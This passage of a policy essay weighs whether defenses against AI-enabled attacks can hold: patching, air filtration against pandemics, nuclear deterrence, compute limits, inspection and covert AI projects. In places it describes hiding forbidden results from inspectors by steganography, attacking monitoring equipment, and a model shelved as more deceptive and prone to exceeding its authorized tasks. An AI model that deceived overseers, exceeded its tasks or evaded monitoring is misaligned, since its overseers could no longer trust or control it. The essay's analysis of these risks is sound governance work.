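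*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that debates about the offense-defense balance overlook most real organizations. What it calls trailing-edge organizations run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. Only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Cisco's *Modernizing U.S. Critical Infrastructure for the AI Era* reports that the seventh most attacked vulnerability of 2025 had a fix that was already ten years old.

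Neglecting security can make sense for a company that nobody bothers to attack. Criminals won't carry out an attack that costs $5,000 in skilled labor and brings in $2,000 on average, but they will if AI cuts the cost to $200. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to invest in security only after attackers have hurt them, and some of the harm falls on customers, who didn't choose the company's level of security.

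Slow patching therefore matters for the idea of a defended territory. Browsers and cloud services may become almost impossible to break into while a town's waterworks still runs a program from 2015. In the United States, state and local bodies manage much of the critical infrastructure, and Lohn notes that these systems are so varied and numerous that defending them all well is hard. AI can write and install updates, but an operator who must keep the water running has good reason to test each one first, and attackers don't have that reason to wait. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that defense can win in well-maintained software. For everything else, it mostly shows that attackers will have a period of unknown length in which to attack.

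Recovery is at least possible. A company with good backups can restore its data after a break-in and close the hole, often within weeks.

### Stopping an airborne disease

A disease's basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. If protective measures push the actual number below one, the outbreak dies out. Buterin's 18-fold cut in transmission combines factors of 4 for cleaner air, 3 for prompt warnings and 1.5 for stronger immunity. The factors multiply because each measure prevents a share of the infections that the others would miss.

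Buterin claims that such measures would stop even measles, one of the most contagious diseases. Its R₀ is usually estimated at 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to between 0.67 and 1, so the claim holds, but with no margin at the upper end. Buterin also gives a looser range of 10 to 20 for the combined reduction. With a tenfold reduction, measles would keep spreading even if its R₀ were 12.

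The factor of 4 for cleaner air also depends on coverage. Suppose equipment cuts transmission to a quarter wherever it is present, and a share c of transmission happens in those places. Transmission through the air then falls by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.75c). The table shows how many people each measles patient would infect if the other two measures worked perfectly.

| Share of transmission in places with clean air | Combined reduction | R₀ of 12 | R₀ of 15 | R₀ of 18 |
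|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 11 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 14 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 18 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With an R₀ of 15, the equipment must cover about 93 percent of transmission. Schools, hospitals and trains would be the obvious places to start, but people also infect each other at home. The factor of 3 for warnings is also hard to achieve. A warning cannot prevent earlier infections, so at least two-thirds of all infections must come after it, and nearly everyone must then stay away from others.

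Partial protection would still be very useful. With half of the transmission covered, each patient infects about 2 people instead of 15. A single first case then leads to about 39 new patients in the fifth round of infections, compared with about 760,000 without protection. That gives doctors time to identify the disease and make a vaccine. Partial protection also lowers the share of people who must be immune to stop the outbreak from 93 percent to 52 percent.

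Air filters have another advantage over many software defenses because they capture particles regardless of the genes inside. A more intelligent designer can make a virus that evades a vaccine, but filters can still capture it if it spreads through the air. Devices that detect infections are easier to evade than filters because they have to recognize the virus, so Buterin's plan needs sensors for unfamiliar viruses as well as ordinary PCR tests.

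Even if each patient infects fewer than one other person, an attacker may infect many people directly. If each patient infects 0.83 others on average, each person infected at the start leads to 1/(1 − 0.83), or about 6, cases in all. An attack that infected a million people at once would therefore make about six million ill before the outbreak ended. Nobody designed measles to defeat these measures, so their success against it does not show that they would also stop a weapon.

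Buterin acknowledges that the estimate does not cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems recognize germs largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the natural enemies that keep bacteria in check might be unable to feed on it. Pushing the reproduction number below one would not stop an organism that could live in soil and water, because it would not need to spread from patient to patient. Buterin replies that mirror life could not produce the sudden and complete victory of *AI 2027*, and he expects the defenses against it to be fairly obvious, though he does not describe them. Since such an organism might be impossible to remove once it had spread, preventing anyone from making it looks much more promising than hardening.

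The time needed to install the equipment may be a larger problem than the physics. A country that refits a tenth of its buildings each year needs more than nine years to reach 93 percent. Buterin expects the second-strongest AI to speed up the work, but he agrees that a short schedule would be unrealistic at today's pace. In the lead-and-delay model, biology has a long response time, and an attacker who sees the work under way has a reason to strike before it is finished. A population cannot recover the way a computer network can, because a vaccine that arrives a year late protects only the people who are still alive.

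### Retaliation after a first strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to respond to a nuclear attack with a devastating strike. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why they expect it to survive advanced AI.

An attacker could try to destroy every enemy weapon at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defenses strong enough to stop whatever is left. AI could help with each, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani think none is likely to become reliable. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar, and a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers are trucks that carry missiles between hiding places. AI could shrink the area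 to search by combining data from many sensors, but the defender can respond with decoys, jamming and netting over roads. Many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI, so a country could keep its deterrent while falling behind technologically.

The attacker also needs to succeed everywhere at the same time. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each of 10 submarines, and a 99 percent chance for each of 100 launchers. If these chances are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 22 percent. It could be higher if they are not independent, because one breakthrough in sensing might reveal all the submarines together. The attacker also cannot rehearse the real attack, and no leader could be sure that the AI's list of targets was complete.

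Communications are the hardest part to judge. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear deterrent, perhaps by delaying a response. But governments use separate systems and bury some command posts hundreds of meters underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if the government no longer exists.

If deterrence holds, it also limits what a country can gain by outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States and South Korea have a combined economic output about a thousand times that of North Korea, but they cannot force it to give up what it most values. This is a strong argument against the idea that an economic lead would automatically become a decisive strategic advantage, though it applies only to countries with nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally.

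### How an AI lead might weaken deterrence

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the earlier pace. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first patrol, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years past the level expected when that submarine retires. The paper does not predict this, and a century of research might not make submarines easy to detect. But new sensors might be fielded faster than submarines, which take decades to plan and replace.

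Winter-Levy sees a partial precedent in the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the Navy became fairly good at following these submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, and the Soviet Union was slow to respond. The advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy accepts that a similar temporary advantage could arise again, especially if AI progress became very fast. A rival could see a fleet of new sensors but might not detect software that extracts more information from existing data.

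The policy researcher Govind Pimpale raises a broader challenge in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which argues that cost has protected deterrence more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, interceptors become the better investment. Cheap satellites and underwater drones could also make it affordable to watch constantly for submarines and mobile launchers.

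The example requires a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's cost, to $100,000, which is more than Pimpale predicts. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In his data on two rocket companies, research and overhead make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of 2 to 3, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale argues that production also includes much office work, and that some parts are expensive mainly because of testing and design. For example, a device that helps a satellite keep its orientation can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

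The main objection to his view of missile defense is that decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, and a lagging country can build more of them without good AI. Winter-Levy adds that a country facing a perfect shield could still find ways to deliver a weapon without missiles. Missile defense also starts from a very low base. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer essay by Pimpale, puts the American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, and imagines a future one with about 100,000 interceptors in space.

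Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to build everything, and puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If that is right, the leader would have to stay ahead for years while its rival could see it launching satellites. Pimpale thinks it could, because better AI would also let it answer each countermeasure faster. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the side hiding its forces usually has the easier task. They disagree mainly about whether cheap countermeasures would stay cheap relative to the systems that defeat them, and no experiment short of war would settle that.

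The two sides also disagree about how complete a first strike has to be. Many scholars hold that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal is pointless, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If leaders accept the second view, AI does not have to enable a perfect first strike to make a nuclear threat more believable.

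A country that feared for its deterrent could add launchers and warheads, raise its alert level or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. These steps might restore its ability to retaliate, but Winter-Levy warns that they also make an accidental war more likely. Both sides could take these steps years before anyone had a working first-strike system. A country disarmed by a first strike would have no way to recover.

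### Technologies nobody has invented

Each of these judgments depends on attackers using familiar methods. An AI far better than humans at research might find new ones, and nobody can test a filter, a program or a submarine against a weapon that has not been invented. Winter-Levy sets this possibility aside before he explains why submarines are hard to find.

History gives some support to those who take the possibility of a surprise breakthrough very seriously. Pruet and colleagues list quantum algorithms for breaking codes, the gene-editing method CRISPR and capable generative AI among the breakthroughs that came as a surprise. In February 2026, they called it an open question whether AI could make such discoveries. By June, Pimpale could cite discoveries in mathematics and physics from OpenAI. A discovery may also stay secret, as public-key encryption did for years after British intelligence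 found it. Rivals may therefore already face a technology they believe nobody has.

Faster research would make surprises more frequent. Suppose each year of research at the old pace has a 1 percent chance of producing a discovery that defeats some vital defense. Over ten years, the chance is about 10 percent. If AI fits a century of research into those ten years, it is about 63 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented, but faster research would raise the risk whether or not anyone could predict the discovery.

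The argument deserves less weight because defenders can make discoveries too, and greater intelligence cannot overcome some limits. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that parts of the search for hidden weapons may be too complex for even extremely advanced AI to compute, though Winter-Levy is unsure about so strong a claim. Mozilla rejects the prediction that AI will find vulnerabilities beyond human understanding, at least in programs that people designed to be understandable. Turning a new principle into a weapon also takes time. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for breaking common codes, decades before anyone could hope to build a quantum computer large enough to use it, and cryptographers used the time to design replacements.

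Someone who gives unknown technologies enough weight can also use this argument to dismiss any defense, including ones that would save many lives from ordinary threats. The argument does not show which defenses are most at risk, although they clearly differ. A proof that a program meets its requirement, a filter that removes all small particles and a store of spare transformers do not depend on predicting the attacker's method, while a virus detector or a submarine's silence largely does.

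How seriously to take the possibility therefore depends on how fast AI progresses and whether people could recover from a surprise. At today's pace, a new kind of software flaw would probably give defenders a few difficult months. In an intelligence explosion, a new way to find submarines might be ready for use before other governments knew it existed. Lalwani thinks very rapid AI progress could change her conclusions about deterrence. She recommends that governments prepare for it even if they consider it unlikely, starting with officials who understand both AI and nuclear weapons.

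## What limits on AI development would keep the balance

Governments could give defenders more time and make surprises rarer by limiting how fast AI improves. A development restraint limits which AI systems anyone may train, rather than how people use them. To protect defended territories, a restraint must keep everyone, including people who train in secret, from building a system that the existing defenses cannot withstand, but it does not have to stop all progress.

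### How strict a limit must be

A covert project is AI development hidden from the people who check agreed limits. A limit is sufficient if the largest covert project that could escape notice is too small to produce a system that breaks the defenses. A project's size depends mainly on its compute, the hardware and processing used to train and run AI. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

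The limit is sufficient as long as H × E is less than C. H is the number of chips that inspectors could miss, and C is the number someone would need, with today's methods, to build a system that breaks the defenses within a year or two. E is the gain from better methods, so it is 3 once one chip does the work of three. If H is 1 million and C is 20 million, a covert project with today's methods has one-twentieth of the chips it needs. Once better algorithms make each chip 20 times as productive, the limit fails even if H stays the same.

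Hardening raises C, the computing power an attacker needs. If cleaner air and better software double C, inspectors can miss twice as many chips without leaving an attacker enough, so defenses and limits can partly replace each other. But nobody has measured C for any real country, so a cautious government would want a wide margin.

Approved projects need a cap on capability too, since a license does not make a system less able to break the defenses. Limits can also create an overhang, which is a stock of unused chips, or of known but banned methods, that would allow a sudden jump in capability if the limits failed. A limit that worked for ten years could therefore leave the world in more danger if it collapsed in the eleventh.

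### Chips, training runs, research and automation

Chips are the easiest to limit because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can produce them. Limiting chips also slows down methods that nobody has thought of yet, if those methods need a lot of computing. But it restricts harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

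A limit on training runs is more selective, because regulators can let companies keep using finished models. Regulators can measure a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, but this measure quickly becomes outdated. Buterin makes this criticism of SB-1047, a proposed California law that would have applied to models costing over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, and models such as o1 moved much of the cost from training to use.

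Unless governments also limit research on algorithms, E keeps growing. To limit it, they would have to judge ideas, which is much harder than counting chips. In a discussion of a plan from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, one commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect that the company's model has become smarter, though the standard tests do not show it. By the time a small American agency has raised the matter with the Indian regulator, European and American companies have copied the technique. The commenter doubts that such regulation could slow progress more than twofold, and trusts governments much more to control chips and factories.

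Another commenter there wants to ban researchers from sharing their discoveries, as the United States has done with sensitive radar and nuclear research. American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories to check compliance. A reply points out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could secretly use it. Such secrecy would do more to stop small groups than to stop the two states most able to run a covert project.

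Governments could also restrict the use of AI to build its successor. This would directly limit the feedback loop that turns a modest lead into a decisive one. But it is hard to draw a line between a programmer who asks an AI to fix a bug and an AI that runs a whole research program. Inspectors would have to look at the work itself, since they could learn little about it by counting chips.

### A ceiling on training

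The strictest of three detailed designs is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. It would last until those dangers are under control, potentially for decades. Its suggested thresholds for new training runs are:

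- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.

One limit would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary home computers.

The two sets of numbers are consistent. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. Less precise arithmetic could halve these times. Someone with $500 million could buy a thousand such clusters and reach the banned level in a day and a half if the connections between them were as fast as those inside a data center. Long-distance connections are much slower,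 but inspectors would still have to look for scattered clusters as well as large buildings.

A fixed threshold becomes weaker as methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow and safe uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors could require monitored runs to use only methods from an approved list. A new algorithm in one of those runs would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. The draft also relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and describes this as practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

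The MIRI researchers believe that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI would make it less effective. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

### A switch for the world's chips

Buterin's proposal would be much less burdensome until somebody used it. He wants the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build a trusted component into industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.

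The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down one data center and keep another running. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing design because he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and governments normally exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. Having to connect every week would also be annoying enough to discourage anyone from extending the system to laptops.

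The switch can only stop machines that contain the component. If the world's stock of AI chips grew fivefold every year and all new chips included the component, older chips would make up a fifth of the stock after one year and 4 percent after two. The switch could stop 90 percent of the world's AI compute after about 17 months, and 99 percent after almost three years. Governments would therefore have to install the switch well before the emergency.

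Buterin calls the switch a temporary stopgap, because a task that takes a supercomputer now may take only a laptop five years later. He thinks one year of wartime effort could accomplish as much as a century of complacency. The value of the pause to a defended territory depends on what the territory can install in that time. Two years would be enough to patch nearly any program and might be enough to put air filters in the most crowded buildings, but would not be enough to put them in all the others.

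### More chips and fewer new methods

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". They want the benefits of advanced AI and think slowing down is the way to get them.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists four principles. Governments would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. Companies would publish what happens in their frontier training centers, including their methods, while the data centers that serve customers would remain private. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels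 of capability. The parties would build new compute in a way that lets them destroy it if the deal fails.

The third of these would help provide the comparable AI that Buterin's stable balance requires. Under Plan A, both countries set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as good as the best human experts, and spend several years using them to work out how to align stronger systems. Alexander argues against simply stopping now because agreements decay. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted decades but had expired by 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

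Most of the improvement before that stop would come from more computing power. The AI Futures Project prefers this because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data center. Some research on algorithms would continue, since aligning AI probably requires it, but companies would have less reason to invest in it because competitors could use whatever they discovered. A commenter reports that one member of the team accepted in a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, and that transparency alone would not be enough.

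People disagree about how capable AIs could become before the limit must apply. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that people would lose control of millions of AIs as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann, whatever the regulations. If so, the approved systems would break the defenses even without a covert project. The AI Futures Project expects guarded data centers and constant monitoring to contain AIs up to about that level, but accepts that governments would have to stop at a lower level if such controls did not work.

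### What inspectors can detect

Inspectors have to confirm that known data centers do only what their owners report, and that nobody is using a large number of chips somewhere else. Known data centers are easier to check. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would start by determining whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that could do some of the monitoring. AI Frontiers likewise proposes inspectors who work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine the equipment by hand. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

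Verification would cost little compared with what companies already spend. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate from Plan A's team that the first verification hardware would cost several billion dollars, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data center. Alexander writes that it would take one or two years to get the technology ready for monitoring a data center without exposing everything it does.

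To find hidden chips, investigators can combine the manufacturers' sales records with electricity use, satellite images, surprise inspections and informants. The team estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that a country could declare. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. Half a million H100s would draw about 350 megawatts, not counting cooling. But newer chips need less electricity for the same work, and an owner could spread them over many sites.

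Even excellent verification would miss a lot of computing power. One of Plan A's targets is to be 99.99 percent confident of having verified 99.9 percent of compute. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, the unverified 0.1 percent is equivalent to 200,000 H100s, which could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. The limit can therefore restrain projects that inspectors can see, but a shortage of chips and good methods, rather than the limit, would hold back a covert project of this size.

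The commenter who cites this target, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, adds that no comparable number exists for research hidden inside approved work. A developer might use steganography to disguise forbidden results as ordinary outputs. The commenter notes that Plan A's supplement on transparency acknowledges this possibility, and thinks researchers could work out how much information a developer could hide this way.

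Somebody could also attack the monitoring equipment. Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, thinks it would be very difficult to secure the equipment against a determined government, especially one with millions of expert-level AIs looking for flaws. He suggests that developers everywhere train their AIs to refuse to look for such flaws, but admits that this is awkward, because defenders have to look for the same flaws to strengthen the equipment.

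### How far a covert project could get

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. The covert project therefore has 0.25 percent of the world's total, which equals 0.5 percent of the amount used for research.

Other figures from the same plan are less favorable. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States clear evidence. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as in the branch. The estimates do not account for the chance that someone discovers the chips later. Alexander writes that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing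 chips. That would leave 3 million of 200 million untraced.

According to a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that presents the plan's own modeling, a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It would have about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. If two governments each ran such a project and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 19 percent.

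If the 30-fold gap refers to the 500,000 hidden chips, a leading company had about 15 million. That number is a rough stand-in for C, but probably a low one, because in the scenario no company had yet built a superintelligence with that many chips. The table shows how many years a covert project would need to match such a company's earlier computing power if every algorithmic improvement leaked to it.

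| Yearly gain in efficiency | 500,000 hidden chips | 1.5 million | 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 19 years | 13 years | 9 years |
| 1.4 times | 10 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| 3 times | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |

Alexander reports that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In this simple model, that holds for the smallest project if algorithms improve slowly, but not for a project with 3 million chips. The table shows that the plan's estimates depend heavily on the number of hidden chips and the pace of published research, but it does not refute them, because the plan's model is far more detailed.

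One discovery could matter more than years of steady progress. *AI 2040* reproduces a passage in which a company comes close to continual learning, where an AI learns on the job from small amounts of data. People everywhere soon hear about the work and realize it would be a "huge gift" to any covert project. If such a method made chips ten times as productive, the smallest project in the table would be short by a factor of 3 instead of 30. With a yearly gain of 1.4 times, it would close that gap in about three years instead of ten.

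A commenter asked the AI Futures Project why a covert project would need over ten years to do what a leading company could have done in one, when everybody can read the algorithms. It replied that compute drives progress and covert projects have very little. Some improvements also work only at large scale, and another commenter estimates that these make up about 90 percent of algorithmic progress. If that is right, and efficiency at large companies triples every year, a covert project's efficiency would grow only about 12 percent a year, and closing a 30-fold gap would take 31 years.

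Hidden chips also wear out. If half of them failed every five years and the owner could not replace them, a yearly gain of 1.4 times would shrink to about 1.2, and the smallest project would need 17 years instead of 10.

On the other hand, a ban on new algorithms might not stop a covert project that already knew how to build a superhuman system, since it might not need any. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalls that the fictional company in *AI 2027* used about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to create one of its superhuman systems, with its chips running at 30 percent of full speed. At that speed, 500,000 H100s would take about eight and a half years to do the same computation. The whole project would take longer, since researchers also need computing power for experiments.

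### What happens if the limits collapse

In the same comment, Plan A's team estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the deal will dissolve or become much weaker before 2040, five times its estimate for a covert project. Davidson's objection concerns this larger risk. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds structures out of dry wood to study the fire.

Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5²) with the compute of 2033 than with that of 2030, and roughly 600 times faster (5⁴) with the compute of 2040. The last column of the table below assumes that 5 percent of the year is spent on waiting that extra chips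 cannot shorten.

| When the deal fails | Growth in compute | Speed of the explosion | Length if it would have lasted a year | Length with unavoidable waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | Unchanged | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25 times | 15 days | 32 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 625 times | 14 hours | 19 days |

The objection about waiting comes from a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. A year of progress in a day would require researchers to avoid almost every such delay at once, which makes the figure of 600 implausible as a forecast. The objection weakens Davidson's main point much less, because a 19-day explosion would still leave defenders no time to refit a hospital and barely enough to install some patches.

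Banned methods would make the jump larger. Since companies publish their research under Plan A, a government that broke the deal could immediately use every banned technique. If those techniques made chips ten times as productive, and this had the same effect as ten times as many chips, an explosion in 2033 would be 125 times faster instead of 25 times. Many more countries and companies would also have enough compute to start one. Each might then be tempted to start one first, for fear that another would.

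How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the chips built under Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed. Another commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that current methods are about to cause an explosion, and for that reason worries that the chips would speed up whatever method eventually caused one.

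### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson leans toward the opposite design, in which governments would ban new chip factories and additional compute but let capability rise slowly through better software. If the deal failed, there would be no large stock of new chips to speed up the race.

Davidson warns that a smaller model might need neuralese, meaning internal reasoning in numbers that people cannot follow, to match a larger model that can reason in readable words. He also warns that better software is more likely to leak. He would reduce the leaks with stronger security, algorithms that work only on a large scale, and software designed for particular chips so that it runs badly on others.

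The AI Futures Project replies that these leaks are the main reason to prefer compute. In the table of covert projects, the smallest project would need 10 to 19 years if algorithms improved by 1.2 to 1.4 times a year, but only three if a hardware freeze let published algorithms improve threefold a year. Plan A also relies on the parties' ability to destroy new chips quickly after a violation. Davidson doubts that they would do so, and on a short enough schedule, even a few days' delay in detecting the violation could be too long.

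A hardware freeze therefore protects better against a collapse, while Plan A protects better against secret research. Plan A's own team thinks a collapse is five times as likely as a successful covert project, so Davidson's concern deserves a great deal of weight unless the new chips could be destroyed in time. He adds that governments can start with a hardware freeze and allow more chips later, but a country that has built valuable data centers will be very reluctant to give them up. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion favors a similar plan, which would heavily restrict chips but let algorithms keep improving, and thinks it would in many cases delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

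Buterin's switch uses the same relationship in reverse. If a tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion 5 times faster, a 90 percent cut should make it 5 times slower, and a 99 percent cut 25 times slower. An explosion that would have lasted a year would then take 5 or 25 years, longer than the pause. But when the pause ended, the idle chips would be available again, along with any methods researchers had discovered in the meantime.

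A more drastic proposal in the same discussion would remove the overhang by destroying much of the stock of chips, chip factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter who suggests it expects rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive a failed agreement. Another participant points out that China has been trying to build its own version of the most advanced chip-printing machines since about 2019 and still has several years to go.

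The AI Futures Project considers this possibly as good as Plan A, but worries about what a few hidden chips could do in a world with hardly any others. In Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips faces rivals that have expert-level AIs and hundreds of millions of chips. After a general dismantling, no rival would have comparable resources. If the covert project's methods became 100 times as efficient, its chips would do the work of 10 million of today's, about two-thirds of the 15 million that a leading company had before the deal.

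The proposal's supporter thinks that spies would probably discover such a project, that its chips would break down within about five years, and that its AI would have to visibly build robots and factories before it could conquer anyone. But attacks with pathogens or software would not require those robots and factories, so even a world with very few chips would still have reason to filter its air and fix security flaws in its software.

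## Who could enforce the limits

The defenses that protect a territory also make it harder for outsiders to enforce limits on its AI development. If a territory is truly secure, outsiders cannot force it to stop training AI.

A country that can repel any invasion might still depend on foreign factories for its chips. Another might protect its people and power grid but leave its data centers open to attack. An enforcer could exploit weaknesses like these without endangering the population.

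### Leverage over a secure country

A country with strong defenses can still agree to limits and let inspectors in. But if its government changes its mind, it can send the inspectors home, and its defenses then protect it from the consequences. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledges that methods for detecting secret violations do nothing to prevent open ones.

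Other states could control the country's chip supply even if it stopped cooperating. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. However, a country under embargo keeps the chips it already has. If half of them fail every five years, the stock shrinks by about 13 percent a year, so the country's effective computing power falls only if its methods improve by less than about 15 percent a year. If they improve threefold a year, which the MIRI draft gives as the historical rate, its effective computing power after a year of embargo is 2.6 times what it was before. An embargo would be much more effective against a country that has not yet built up a large stock.

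Sanctions work even more slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear program in 2006, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit the program in return for the lifting of most of them. A government that expects superintelligence within two years might decide it can endure two years of lost trade.

The most direct solution is for the country to harden everything except the data centers that train frontier AI, so that rivals can stop a training run but cannot conquer the country. However, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the AI, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. That requires a wide gap between what a state can do and what a criminal group can do. If AI lets a small group break into anything that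 only a national intelligence agency could break into a year earlier, the gap narrows, and criminals can steal the AI from a data center left open to hacking by rival states. The gap is wider for physical attacks, because few criminals have cruise missiles. A data center with excellent software security and no air defense would therefore come closer to meeting both requirements.

### Developers

A developer can stop its own training run without getting past anyone's defenses. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the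 entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks today's models can, so an extra year or two would be valuable.

There is some evidence that companies will hold back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI gave up a product while its competitors were selling theirs, which shows that internal tests can stop a release. But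 the company had already trained the model, and a dangerous system can threaten a neighboring country even while it stays on the developer's computers, as the 2026 break-ins showed.

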